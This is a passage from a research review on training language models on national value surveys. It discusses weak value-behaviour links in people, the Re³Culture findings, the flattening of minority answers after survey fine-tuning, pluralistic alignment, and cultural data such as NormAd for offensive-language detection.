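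A national profile satisfies few of these conditions. It changes many values at once, most of them slightly, and some must be raised. Unadapted models lean towards autonomy and tolerance, so moving one towards a more traditional country means raising Tradition and Conformity. When Nie and colleagues raised those two values, the verdicts on the relevant disputes moved by about one point or less in every model, and raising Conformity moved them in the wrong direction in two of the three models.

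## Why do broad values predict specific choices so weakly?

Broad values predict specific choices weakly in people as well as in language models, so training methods cannot fully explain poor transfer. Li and colleagues justified CultureLLM with the theory that people's opinions agree with what they do. Psychologists have debated that theory since the 1930s. The evidence supports it mainly when the opinion is about the specific act being predicted, which value surveys rarely ask about.

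### Attitudes and behaviour in people

In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere published an account of his travels across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Almost every hotel and restaurant served them courteously. When he wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, nearly all that replied said no. The study had a flaw, since the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. But similar results accumulated, and in 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed the research and concluded that correlations between attitudes and actions were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

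Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, attribute most of these failures to using general attitudes to predict specific acts. Two people who think equally well of their church may show it differently, one by giving money and the other by organising a picnic. A researcher who records only donations will find that attitudes to the church predict little. In one study, participants reported which of 100 religious acts they had performed. Their general attitudes to religion typically predicted any single act poorly, but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a score that combined all 100.

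Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, had turned this idea into a rule that psychologists call the principle of compatibility. An act has a target, an action, a context and a time. For example, someone might enrol (action) in an evening course (target) at the local college (context) next term (time). An attitude should predict the act well if researchers measure both for the same four elements, at the same level of detail. A person's attitude to enrolling in that course next term is compatible with the act, but their attitude to education is not. Their review of existing studies found strong relationships between attitudes and behaviour only where at least the target and the action matched.

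In *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, Kraus pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behavior. Eight of the studies measured both a general attitude and an attitude to the act itself. In those eight, the general attitude correlated with the act at 0.13 and the specific one at 0.54. These eight provide better evidence than a comparison of unrelated studies because they varied only how closely the attitude matched the act in specificity.

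The table converts these correlations into something easier to picture. If one picks two people at random, how often does the one with the more favourable attitude also score higher on the behaviour? For data that follow a bell curve, the answer is

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. Real data on single acts do not follow a bell curve, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

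| Attitude | Behaviour | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a general object | One act | 0.13 | 54% |
| Average of 88 studies | Average of 88 studies | 0.38 | 62% |
| To the act itself | The same act | 0.54 | 68% |
| To religion in general | 100 religious acts combined | 0.61 to 0.71 | 71% to 75% |

The WVS question about the importance of family specifies a target but no action, context or time. A Reddit dispute has all four, for example refusing a loan to a particular friend just after getting out of debt. In content moderation even the target differs, because the model judges a post, while the survey questions are about God, work or parents. The principle of compatibility would therefore predict weak transfer from the WVS to both tasks, but the principle describes people, and a model might generalise differently.

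### From values to choices

Values are even broader than attitudes to an object. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reports that in earlier studies the correlations between general moral values and specific moral acts did not exceed 0.2 to 0.3, so values accounted for at most 4% to 9% of the variation in behaviour. Its own three studies compared people's answers to two moral values questionnaires with what they said they did in daily life, including volunteering and following COVID-19 rules. General values again predicted little, while values that the researchers tailored to the context did somewhat better.

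One explanation for the weak link uses a four-stage model of moral decisions. A person has to notice that a value is at stake, judge which action is right, form an intention and carry it out. In a made-up example where each stage succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the person would act on the value only 41% of the time. A language model that judges a dispute needs only the first two stages, because it does not have to act on its verdict. Social pressure and practical difficulty also weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour, according to *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies. Both matter less for a model that only gives a verdict.

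The judging stage depends on how people see the particular options. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which participants read about situations with two possible actions that expressed different values. Their values were related to how attractive they found each action and to which one they chose. Once the researchers controlled for attractiveness, values had no further effect on the choice. A model that has learned only a country's values would still have to infer how attractive people there find each option.

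The link is weak on average, but *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* cites several studies in which Schwartz's values were associated with many specific behaviours. The strength of the link also differs between values. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* summarises research in which people's ratings of tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviours, while their ratings of security were only marginally related to theirs. Nie and colleagues found almost the reverse in language models, where Security had the largest average effect on verdicts and Tradition did not carry over. Their evidence on Tradition is thin, but a developer can't use findings about people to predict which values will transfer in a model.

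### Questionnaires and concrete situations in four Asian countries

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* compares people's questionnaire answers with the values they apply to concrete cases. Its dataset, Re³Culture, covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The abstract reports more than 700 participants, while the detailed count lists 924, including 342 from Singapore. Participants needed a sustained connection to the culture and some familiarity with language models. The researchers aimed for a mix of ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups, but they don't claim that the sample is representative of each country.

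Participants first completed Hofstede's questionnaire and a 21-item version of Schwartz's. They then chose a topic and a question, such as whether to accept a classmate's exam notes when you might not be able to return the favour. Most candidate questions came from chat logs and existing datasets, and GPT-5.2 had removed any that seemed unrealistic or that a fact or rule would settle. Participants could continue with a question only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for its importance to their culture's values, for how differently other cultures would answer it, and for how likely it was to come up in real life.

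For each question, participants selected the values that mattered from a list of up to 12, added others if they wished, ranked them and wrote an answer. They did this once for what they thought their community expected and once for themselves. On whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight, one Singaporean ranked "modesty" first for the community but "rewarding competence" first for themselves. The dataset contains 6,402 such records.

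The researchers then tested whether the order of values from a person's questionnaire matched that person's order in a concrete case. It matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random ordering. Questionnaires from people with more dissimilar profiles did worse, which suggests the small advantage is real.

The order of values also changed with the topic. The researchers gave the first-ranked value in each record a weight of 2 and the other selected values a weight of 1, then converted the weights into shares. Conformity's share was above Self-direction's on law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153) but well below it on personal life choices (0.115 to 0.361), so a single national ranking of the two values would be wrong for one of these topics.

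Part of this reversal may have arisen because each question had its own list of values, and the lists for legal questions may have included more Conformity values. The shares are also averages, so they don't show that the same individuals reversed their priorities. Neither objection changes the practical point for developers, which is that legal questions involve different values from career questions.

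### Is the 53% figure too low?

The link could be stronger than the test suggests. The questionnaire has only 21 items for ten values, so one careless answer can reverse the order of two values. Participants also never ranked values twice for the same question, because they had to choose a new subtopic each time. We therefore don't know how consistent their rankings would have been, or how high the figure could go.

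The comparison also depends on a language model, GPT-5.4, which assigned each value that participants had selected to exactly one of Schwartz's ten values. "Making your own major life choices" clearly belongs to Self-direction, but "maintaining a healthy work-life balance" does not clearly fit any of the ten. If the model misclassified such a value, the error affected every participant who had selected it.

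Discarded ties are less of a problem. When a participant's questionnaire gave two values the same score, the researchers left the pair out. Such ties are probably common, since each score is the average of about two answers on a six-point scale, but they give no basis for a prediction, and counting them as coin flips would have pulled the result closer to 50%. The researchers also gave all values below first place the same weight, so the test ignores whether a person ranked a value second or third. This loses information but doesn't obviously push the figure up or down.

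A simple calculation shows how much random error could matter. Suppose that a share q of the comparisons were pure coin flips because of careless answers and wrong assignments. The accuracy on the remaining comparisons would be

accuracy = 50% + 3% / (1 − q)

If the choices in half the comparisons were random, the questionnaire would correctly predict 56% of the rest. If three quarters were random, it would correctly predict 62% of the rest. For that accuracy to reach 80%, nine out of ten would have to be random, which is hard to believe because the participants had passed attention checks and reviewers had read every record.

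The calculation does not account for how the comparisons were chosen. The test included only values that a participant had already selected as relevant, usually about three per question. A questionnaire may be better at predicting which values people select than which of those they put first. The researchers also made the test difficult on purpose by keeping only questions where different priorities could lead to different answers. The questionnaire might predict more on easier questions.

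The link is therefore probably stronger than the 53% suggests, but still weak. The 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 by the formula for bell-shaped data, not far from the 0.13 between general attitudes and single acts. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since one concerns how values rank within a person and the other how people rank against each other.

### What else Re³Culture found

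Values differed almost as much within countries as between them. On Schwartz's questionnaire, scored from 0 to 5, demographic groups within the same culture differed by 0.306 points per value, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Some of the 0.306 is probably chance, because small groups' averages vary more than whole samples' averages. Even so, a model that matches the Japanese average may be about as far from some Japanese groups as another country's average is.

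The researchers also had language models answer as members of each culture. They tested general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5, models developed in the region, and versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on WVS answers or other cultural data. Telling the models which culture or person to represent generally brought their Schwartz profiles closer to the community's, but the profiles of random subsets of real participants were still considerably closer.

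The simulated participants were too much alike. They resembled adults aged 18 to 44 more than older people and, in Singapore, the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities more than smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture, their answers were also closer to what people thought their community expected than to what people valued themselves. The models may have learned a country's public image better than its people's own views.

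Role-playing instructions brought the general-purpose models' answers closer to people's on Hofstede's questionnaire, but did not consistently do so on the concrete questions. A model can therefore match people better on a questionnaire without getting closer to the priorities they apply to actual cases.

Developers could replace questionnaires with records of which chatbot replies people prefer, but a model trained on such preferences from PRISM, an older dataset, would learn mostly what people find helpful. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort the reasons PRISM users gave in 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual content. The share mentioning such agreement was 10.4% even in the quarter of cases where the preferred and rejected replies differed most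 in values. Values may have influenced more choices than this, because people don't always state or even know their reasons.

People's answers alone do not reveal their values either. Two Singaporeans agreed that neighbours should not pressure residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One ranked educating people with facts first and using resources wisely second, while the other ranked the freedom to choose how to live first. Their different priorities might matter if someone asked them for advice, but not for a task that only needed a yes or no.

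Knowing how people rank their values is not enough to determine their answers to specific questions. A language model judged 95.3% of participants' answers consistent with their ranked values. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the answers unchanged, the model still judged 84.5% consistent. Either the model was lenient, or the same answer often fits more than one ranking.

### Four causes of the gap

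Four problems can keep a model's survey alignment from predicting its performance on a task: survey values are abstract, they are averaged over many people, the model may lack relevant knowledge, and the task may require a different answer format. Averaging and missing knowledge can hardly explain the 53% result, because the researchers compared each participant's choices with that person's own questionnaire answers, and the questions were about a culture the participant knew well. Abstraction, answer format and measurement error could still explain it. A model trained on a national profile may have all four problems.

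Broad values omit distinctions that decide specific cases. According to *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, people in Turkey value equality as much as people elsewhere but attach less importance to gender equality. A model that had learned only how highly Turks rate equality could misjudge many Turks' views on a dispute about a daughter's inheritance. Context can also reverse a person's sincere priorities. Van den Berg and colleagues imagine a civil servant who generally puts fairness above loyalty and refuses to issue a friend's permit without due procedure. If the friend and a stranger were drowning, the same person would save the friend rather than toss a coin. Surveying more people would not fix either problem, though asking more specific questions might. Nie and colleagues got better transfer from action-oriented wording, which fits this explanation.

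A value profile averaged over many people may suit few of them. If the Singaporean who personally ranked competence above modesty asked for advice about a promotion, a model with an accurate picture of Singapore's expectations might recommend modesty. That would fit the community as this participant saw it, but not the participant's own priorities. Averaging does less harm in content moderation when the model is meant to predict the majority label.

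A model may also lack knowledge that value surveys don't cover. Van den Berg and colleagues give the example of a girl who is screaming, either because friends are teasing her or because bullies are harassing her. An observer who cares deeply about preventing harm will do nothing if they mistake the bullies for friends. A model could answer every WVS question as Turks do and still miss an abusive post because it doesn't know the slang. A developer could test whether the model needs linguistic knowledge rather than different values by explaining the slang in the prompt and checking whether it then labels the post correctly.

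Two measures of the same subject can correlate less strongly when their answer formats differ. In a study that Ajzen and colleagues describe, participants stated their intention to exercise over the next four weeks in two ways. The number of times they planned to exercise correlated at 0.60 with the number of times they later reported exercising, while their rating of how likely they were to exercise correlated at 0.44. Models may have a similar problem. In the Singaporean experiment by Tan and colleagues, training improved models' choice of numbered options far more than their written answers. Asking a model the same question once with numbered options and once in free text would show how much of a gap comes from the format.

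## Whose values does a national profile leave out?

A national profile leaves out people who disagree with their country's typical answer, and training a model to match survey answers can remove their views from its output. Suppose 60% of a group answer A and 40% answer B, and a model scores a point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member. A model that always answers A matches 60% of the time. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time matches 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so training to maximize this score favors never answering B.

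If a share p of the group answer A and the model answers A with probability q, then

match rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Whenever p is above one half, raising q raises the match rate. Even a majority of 51% makes "always A" the best strategy.

Supervised fine-tuning on individual respondents' answers need not favour the majority. The majority's answers dominate when researchers use the most common answer as the label, reward exact matches, or always take the trained model's most probable option.

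Ziaei ran into this problem with a reward based on the human distribution. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Here the reward for an answer was the share of a country's respondents who gave it, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. In the group above, the reward would be 1 for A and 0.67 for B, so the average reward is 1 for always answering A and 0.87 for answering in proportion to the group. After this training, the standard deviation of Qwen 3.5 9B's answers fell from 73% to 21% of the standard deviation of people's answers.

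### Alignment rose and variety fell

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured how survey training affects variety in six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the WVS answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Bolivia, China and the United States, and tested it on 80 others per country. Each prompt described a person by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and asked one of 31 questions. Training and testing used the same questions.

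To compare two answers, they used soft accuracy, which gives partial credit when the options have an order:

soft accuracy = 1 − (distance between the answers) / (number of options − 1)

On a four-point scale, a pair of answers of 2 and 3 scores 0.67. If the options have no order, a pair scores 1 if the answers are identical and 0 if they differ.

Both measures use this formula. Alignment is the average soft accuracy between the model's answer for a persona and the real person's answer. Diversity is the average of 1 − soft accuracy between the model's answers for two personas from different countries. Both range from 0 to 100.

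Training raised alignment in every model, and the gains ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma-2 to 11.9 points for Mistral. Diversity fell below 11 in all of them. The table shows each model's values before and then after training on all 14 countries.

| Model | Diversity | Different options chosen per question | Answers matching the most common human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.48 → 1.07 | 40.9% → 47.6% |
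| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.06 → 1.51 | 40.8% → 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.31 → 1.65 | 41.6% → 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.66 → 1.06 | 40.6% → 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.39 → 1.42 | 38.5% → 52.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.64 → 1.19 | 40.2% → 54.8% |
| People | 37.9 | 3.61 | 50.0% |

Zhang and colleagues are only half right that the models gain alignment by anchoring on the majority. After training, Qwen2.5 settled on barely more than one answer per question, but only 56% of its answers were the most common human one.

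One question asked respondents how much they trust people of another nationality. Most (53.8%) chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models always chose "do not trust very much", which 26.9% of respondents chose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' answer is a safe choice because it is close to most people's answers. But under their scoring formula, always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored about 0.79, against 0.74 for the models' answer.

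### How much of the flattening is real?

The human figure of 37.9 overstates how much countries differ because it also includes ordinary disagreement within each country. If two countries both split 60% yes and 40% no on a question, a random person from one would disagree with a random person from the other 48% of the time, even though the countries have the same split.

Zhang and colleagues also had the models always output their most probable answer. A model that had learned the 60/40 split perfectly would answer A every time and seem to have no variety. They tested the untrained models the same way, so the fall in variety is real, but some minority views may survive in the probabilities without appearing in the output.

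Ziaei checked for this in two models given preference training on WVS answers. Raising the sampling temperature to 1, so that the models chose each option with the probability they assigned it, changed only 3.7% of answers in one model and 7.1% in the other. Minority views had largely disappeared from these models' probabilities as well as their answers. Nobody has run the same check on the six models in the table.

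Zhang and colleagues attribute the flattening to a low-rank bias in neural networks, which is a tendency to learn solutions that use few independent patterns. On this account, fine-tuning therefore keeps the strongest cultural signals and drops the weaker ones.

The evidence comes from the 100 most active neurons in each layer, recorded for every question and pooled over all the questions. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in this set before training were still in it afterwards. The number of newly active neurons was usually less than half the size of the original set, and about a quarter of its size in Qwen2.5.

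This shows that the models process the questions differently after training, but not that a lack of capacity caused the flattening. The number of active neurons is only a rough measure of the number of independent patterns. A model that has learned to give everyone the same answer may also need fewer neurons, in which case the flattening would have caused the drop in active neurons. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not established causation. A useful test would be to train the same model once on majority answers and once on full distributions. If variety survived only in the second case, the training target would explain the flattening better than the network's capacity does.

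### Nigeria loses most

Ziaei also tested a much larger model, Tulu 3 with 70 billion parameters. After preference training on the survey, it predicted 57.9% of individual answers correctly, the best result in the study, but kept only half of the spread in human answers. It kept 70% to 87% of the spread in five Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria.

Some loss of variation is unavoidable, because people who fit the same description give different answers. Ziaei estimated that a perfect predictor, giving each type of person that type's average answer, would keep about 31% of the spread in Nigerians' answers. The model kept about a third of that, so it also lost much of the variation between types of Nigerians that the survey shows.

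Survey training made this worse, but general instruction training started it. The original Llama 3.1 70B, from which Tulu 3 was built, varied its answers somewhat more than people do, and did so equally for Western and other countries. Instruction training then halved the spread and opened the gap between the two groups of countries.

Zhang and colleagues also report harm to Nigerians, but their figures are mixed. For the worst-matched Nigerian group, alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 in Qwen2.5 but rose in three of the other five models. It fell in all six only when the researchers left the United States and Australia out of the training data, though one might have expected removing two Western countries to help Nigerians.

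Training a model on a neglected group's answers can leave another group neglected instead. When Czolgowski and Iyasele corrected a Polish model for five American groups, older Chinese people became its worst-represented group.

### Smaller groups instead of countries

Country is not always the best predictor of a person's values. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) predicted WVS answers from personal attributes with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. For some questions, religion, income or occupation predicted answers better than country did. Religion and country are closely related, so religion's measured importance may partly reflect information that country also provides, though this is less of a concern for income.

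Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced national profiles with groups of people who share 11 attributes, including country, age, education, income and religion. They kept a group's answer to a question only if all its members agreed. To measure agreement they used Shannon entropy:

H = −(sum of p × log p over the options)

where p is the share choosing each option. H is 0 when everyone agrees and about 0.67 for a 60/40 split, using natural logarithms. In the United States, nearly half of the survey questions had an entropy above 1.

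The filter is weaker than it looks because only 32.8% of the samples shared a profile with anyone else, so the other 67.2% passed automatically. Two people with the same profile may also agree by chance, as two random members of the 60/40 group would 52% of the time. Where the filter found disagreement, it discarded the answers, which removed about 9.2% of the samples. DVMap describes people in more detail than a national profile does, but it leaves out disagreement within a group.

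The 56,152 remaining samples cover 16 questions in 10 countries. The model has to reason about how a person's attributes relate to the question, weigh each option and then choose one. Reinforcement learning rewards it for matching the recorded answer exactly.

On new combinations of attributes, the trained Qwen3-8B answered correctly 48.6% of the time, compared with 48.5% for GPT-4o and 45.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, neither of which had this training. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's results on three kinds of test.

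| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of attributes | 36.2% | 49.0% |
| Eight new countries | 36.9% | 48.4% |
| Seven new questions | 34.3% | 36.3% |

The model applied what it learned about groups much better to other countries than to other questions. Results also varied widely between questions. Accuracy rose 13 points on confidence in the courts but fell 6 points on trust in people one meets for the first time, even though the training data included a question about trusting people one knows.

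The people in the first test were filtered the same way as those in the training data, so the test also left out known disagreement. On Qwen3-4B, the strict filter gave 47.9% accuracy, and keeping divided groups with their majority answer gave 46.5%. That 1.4-point advantage might disappear on a test that included the divided groups. Accuracy was also lowest on the most contested questions (a correlation of −0.86 with entropy), where a national profile leaves out the most people.

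### Training on the whole distribution

Instead of a single answer, the training target can be the share of people who chose each option. The penalty for a question is then

penalty = −(sum of P × log Q over the options)

where P is the human share and Q is the model's probability. For the 60/40 group, the penalty is 0.67 if the model gives A a probability of 60%, 0.98 at 90% and 1.85 at 99%. Overconfidence in the majority answer now costs the model something. Training on many individual answers has the same optimum, but with only 20 respondents per country the shares are much noisier.

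*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) applied this idea to whole countries. Predictions improved even for countries and questions not in the training data, but still varied less than people's answers.

More recently, Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters on American opinion polls. On questions the model had not seen, its mean Wasserstein distance from the human distributions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting only the temperature, with one setting for all questions, brought the distance to 0.17, so distribution training did more than make the model less confident. Jo also trained a model in a similar way on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and it lost some of its creative ability as a side effect.

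The method works better for some models than for others. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared it with two methods that need no such training, using 1,191 new questions and 131 countries. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and human distributions, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
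| Prompt naming the country | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Training on distributions | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Simulated demographic groups | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Distribution training gave the best result of all with Mistral, but with Qwen2.5 it did worse than a simple prompt. Wu and colleagues ran it once per model for comparison with their own method, so better settings might have improved the Qwen2.5 result.

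Their own method, in the last row, builds demographic groups from public statistics, has a language model write several perspectives for each group, and averages the answers. Using one perspective per group made the predictions much worse. Weighting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, apparently because the errors were greater for larger groups. The method can therefore predict a country's answers fairly well without accurately modeling its population.

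*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* describes another way to restore variety without training. It builds personas from real respondents' answers to the questions behind the cultural map, and the largest gains came in poorly represented countries such as Ghana. The personas' answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out but also moves their average towards the middle of the scale, so the method then reweights the probabilities to restore the original average. The calibrated answers came much closer to human variety, but the method needs survey data from the country being simulated.

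### A good match can still be wrong

A model can match a country's distribution without having learned anything about the country. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Mongolia was the second-closest match, among 66 countries and regions, to the distributions that OLMo-3.1-32B stated when no country was specified. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so a vague estimate fitted them well.

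A perfect national match can also hide large errors about the groups within a country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an invented example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures correctly predicts 50% for the country but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

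Answers can also vary too much. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state a distribution and then drew answers from it, the spread rose from 61% of the human level to 134%. On the importance of family, about which nearly everyone agrees, the spread was twice the human level. Accuracy fell by 12 points, but some of that drop was unavoidable, because drawing answers in proportion to how common they are matches fewer people than always giving the most common answer. If 60% of people choose one of two answers and 40% choose the other, the first method is right 52% of the time and the second 60%.

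### Three aims that call for different answers

Whether a model should reproduce a population's views depends on what the model is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can accommodate disagreement among people. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot whether to return to work after having a child, in a country where 70% of people think mothers should stay at home.

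Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population would. The chatbot would tell seven out of ten such women to stay at home. This approach suits a simulated survey but not advice. It also requires choosing a population, and the right choice is far from obvious for a chatbot with users all over the world.

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified perspective. If the woman says that her career matters most, the chatbot bases its advice on that. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment and personalisation as steerable pluralism, but the two can conflict. Steering towards "her culture" may produce the advice she wants to question, and steering towards a whole country doesn't determine the answer when its people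 disagree.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable views. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. The chatbot would explain why many people around her expect mothers to stay at home, why others disagree, and what each choice might involve. Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and a model that gives a fringe view the same space as a well-supported one creates a false balance.

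Most research on survey alignment does not test this last aim. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that specified both the kind of pluralism and the people whose answers defined success. Four of them tested Overton pluralism, all for a population as a whole rather than for particular countries or subgroups. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views, so the aim is at least technically feasible. But a developer who wants a chatbot to explain the range of opinion within Turkey has few tested methods available.

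### Stereotypes and rights

Sorensen and colleagues warn that describing people by broad attributes risks stereotyping them. A Nigerian who mentions her nationality to a flattened model gets the answer it gives for nearly every Nigerian. Finer descriptions reduce this risk but don't remove it. Wu and colleagues use a language model to discard combinations of attributes that it rates as implausible, and they acknowledge that this may exclude real minorities.

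A majority view may also conflict with other people's rights. One WVS question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The 70-billion-parameter model that Ziaei trained answered 1 for all 1,544 simulated respondents. That was also the most common human answer, but the human average was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. A researcher planning a campaign against domestic violence could not use this model, because its answers don't reflect the attitudes the campaign has to change. But if a Kenyan woman asks a chatbot whether her husband was entitled to hit her, the chatbot should not base its answer on the distribution of Kenyan survey responses.

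Sorensen and colleagues recognise this problem with distributional pluralism and suggest restricting a model to reasonable answers. Content moderation needs a similar limit. In a country where most people consider homosexuality unjustifiable, a model aligned to the majority's values might let through abuse of gay users that the platform's rules forbid. Survey training transfers so weakly to moderation that this may rarely happen, but a developer who hopes for better transfer has to plan for it.

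There is also a serious case for local values. An unadapted model's answers are much closer to Finland's than to Jordan's, so it isn't neutral. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that can't be steered away from its default values is of little use to people who don't share them. If a company in California decides which Jordanian views are acceptable, Jordanians may reasonably question its right to do so.

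A survey doesn't give anyone that right either. Respondents reported what they believe about God, family or divorce, but nobody asked them how a chatbot should treat a neighbour who disagrees. Letting users choose their own values within fixed limits that protect other people seems easier to defend than imposing the company's values or the majority's. People will still dispute where the limits belong, but within them a Jordanian who doesn't believe in God could get advice that fits her own values, which a national profile would have left out.

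## Which cultural data transfer better than survey answers?

No kind of cultural data has reliably transferred better than survey answers. Training on short social situations paired with the local norm greatly improved one model's detection of offensive language, but made little difference in two others. Another method improved content moderation by using the survey answers themselves to reward what a model writes. Simulated conversations and native speakers' word associations bring models closer to a country's survey answers, but their developers did not test them on a practical task. All these experiments trained open models with at most 9 billion parameters.

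### Social situations with the local norm

*NormAd* (2024) introduced about 2,600 short situations about etiquette in 75 countries. In one set in Britain, Elena texts her friend Tom to ask whether it is a good time to visit, then asks after arriving whether he needs her to leave by a certain time. The model must judge whether her behaviour is socially acceptable. It may be given only an abstract value or an explicit rule for such cases as a guide. By the principle of compatibility, a concrete story like this should be more helpful than a general survey question for judging particular cases.

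Adilazuarda and colleagues trained new adapters on NormAd, on Wikipedia articles about each culture, and on mixtures of these with the survey answers. Both new sources were small and uneven across languages. NormAd supplied 239 samples for Arabic but only 27 for Korean, and the Wikipedia articles ranged from 76 sentences for Spanish to 434 for English.

The table gives three instruction-tuned models' F1 scores on offensive language. C-Dist, in brackets, compares each culture's own adapter with the best adapter on that culture's posts. Scores for the trained models are averages of three runs.

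| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.00 | 40.43 | 49.13 |
| Survey | 29.61 (0.76) | 39.22 (0.81) | 48.05 (0.92) |
| Wikipedia | 35.39 (0.81) | 36.67 (0.83) | 44.21 (0.89) |
| NormAd | 38.42 (0.85) | 37.10 (0.79) | 48.31 (0.91) |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 31.19 (0.78) | 37.25 (0.80) | 46.00 (0.90) |
| Survey and NormAd | 40.94 (0.89) | 40.01 (0.83) | 47.67 (0.94) |
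| All three | 38.21 (0.76) | 37.90 (0.73) | 44.13 (0.86) |

Adding NormAd to the survey answers raised Llama's score by 11.3 points, far more than scores varied between runs. Gemma gained 0.8 points and Qwen lost 0.4, and both remained slightly below their untrained scores. Llama started as the weakest of the three, and the training brought it to about the level of the untrained Gemma.

The survey answers contributed little to Llama's gain, since NormAd alone reached 38.42. Llama's F1 was almost nine points higher with NormAd alone than after survey training, even though slightly more of its answers were unusable (11.7% versus 10.8%), so better formatting cannot explain the gain.

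Llama may simply have learned to judge behaviour. Deciding whether Elena acted acceptably is much more like deciding whether a post is offensive than like rating the importance of family, so that practice could help with posts from any country. The comparison between adapters supports this in part. In the results that Adilazuarda and colleagues print in full for the mixture of survey answers and NormAd, a culture's own adapter reached 88% of the best score on average, and an adapter for another culture reached 80%. With survey answers alone, the figures were 76% and 72%. Adding NormAd thus doubled the matching adapter's advantage from four points to eight, which suggests some cultural learning. But about two thirds of the rise in C-Dist also occurred with adapters for other cultures.

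Of the ten adapters, only the Spanish one scored best on its own culture's posts. The Greek adapter had the highest average across all ten cultures when scores were measured relative to the best score on each culture's tests.

### Adding Wikipedia

The paper's abstract says narratives from Wikipedia and NormAd "consistently improve cultural distinctiveness". Of the mixtures in the table, only survey answers with NormAd did so. Adding only Wikipedia to the survey answers raised C-Dist slightly for Llama and lowered it slightly for Gemma and Qwen. Combining all three sources gave Llama the same C-Dist as survey answers alone and lowered it for the other two models. A heading in the preprint by Adilazuarda and colleagues credits both sources with better C-Dist, but the corresponding heading in the later EMNLP version credits only NormAd.

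Adding Wikipedia to survey answers and NormAd lowered both F1 and C-Dist in all three models, although the researchers also write that this combination gives the most reliable balance overall. Wikipedia helped only on MMLU, the general knowledge test, where Llama rose from 50.4 to 52.6 and Gemma from 55.2 to 64.9. A developer who wants to detect offensive posts would do better to leave Wikipedia out.

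The choice of articles may be part of the problem. For Portuguese, Spanish and English, the researchers used articles on the cultures of Portugal, Spain and England, but their survey answers came from Brazil (Portuguese), Argentina and Mexico (Spanish), and the United States (English). Encyclopaedia articles also contain a lot of history and geography, which seldom help to decide whether a post is an insult.

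In the mixtures, the survey answers did clearly help the models give usable answers. After training on NormAd alone, Llama gave unusable answers to 72% of the MMLU questions and Gemma to 83%, so their scores fell sharply. When the researchers added the survey answers, the unusable answers disappeared and Llama scored 50.4, compared with 45.4 before any of this training. The survey answers may have helped mainly by giving the models continued training in choosing an option.

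### Rewarding answers that fit a norm

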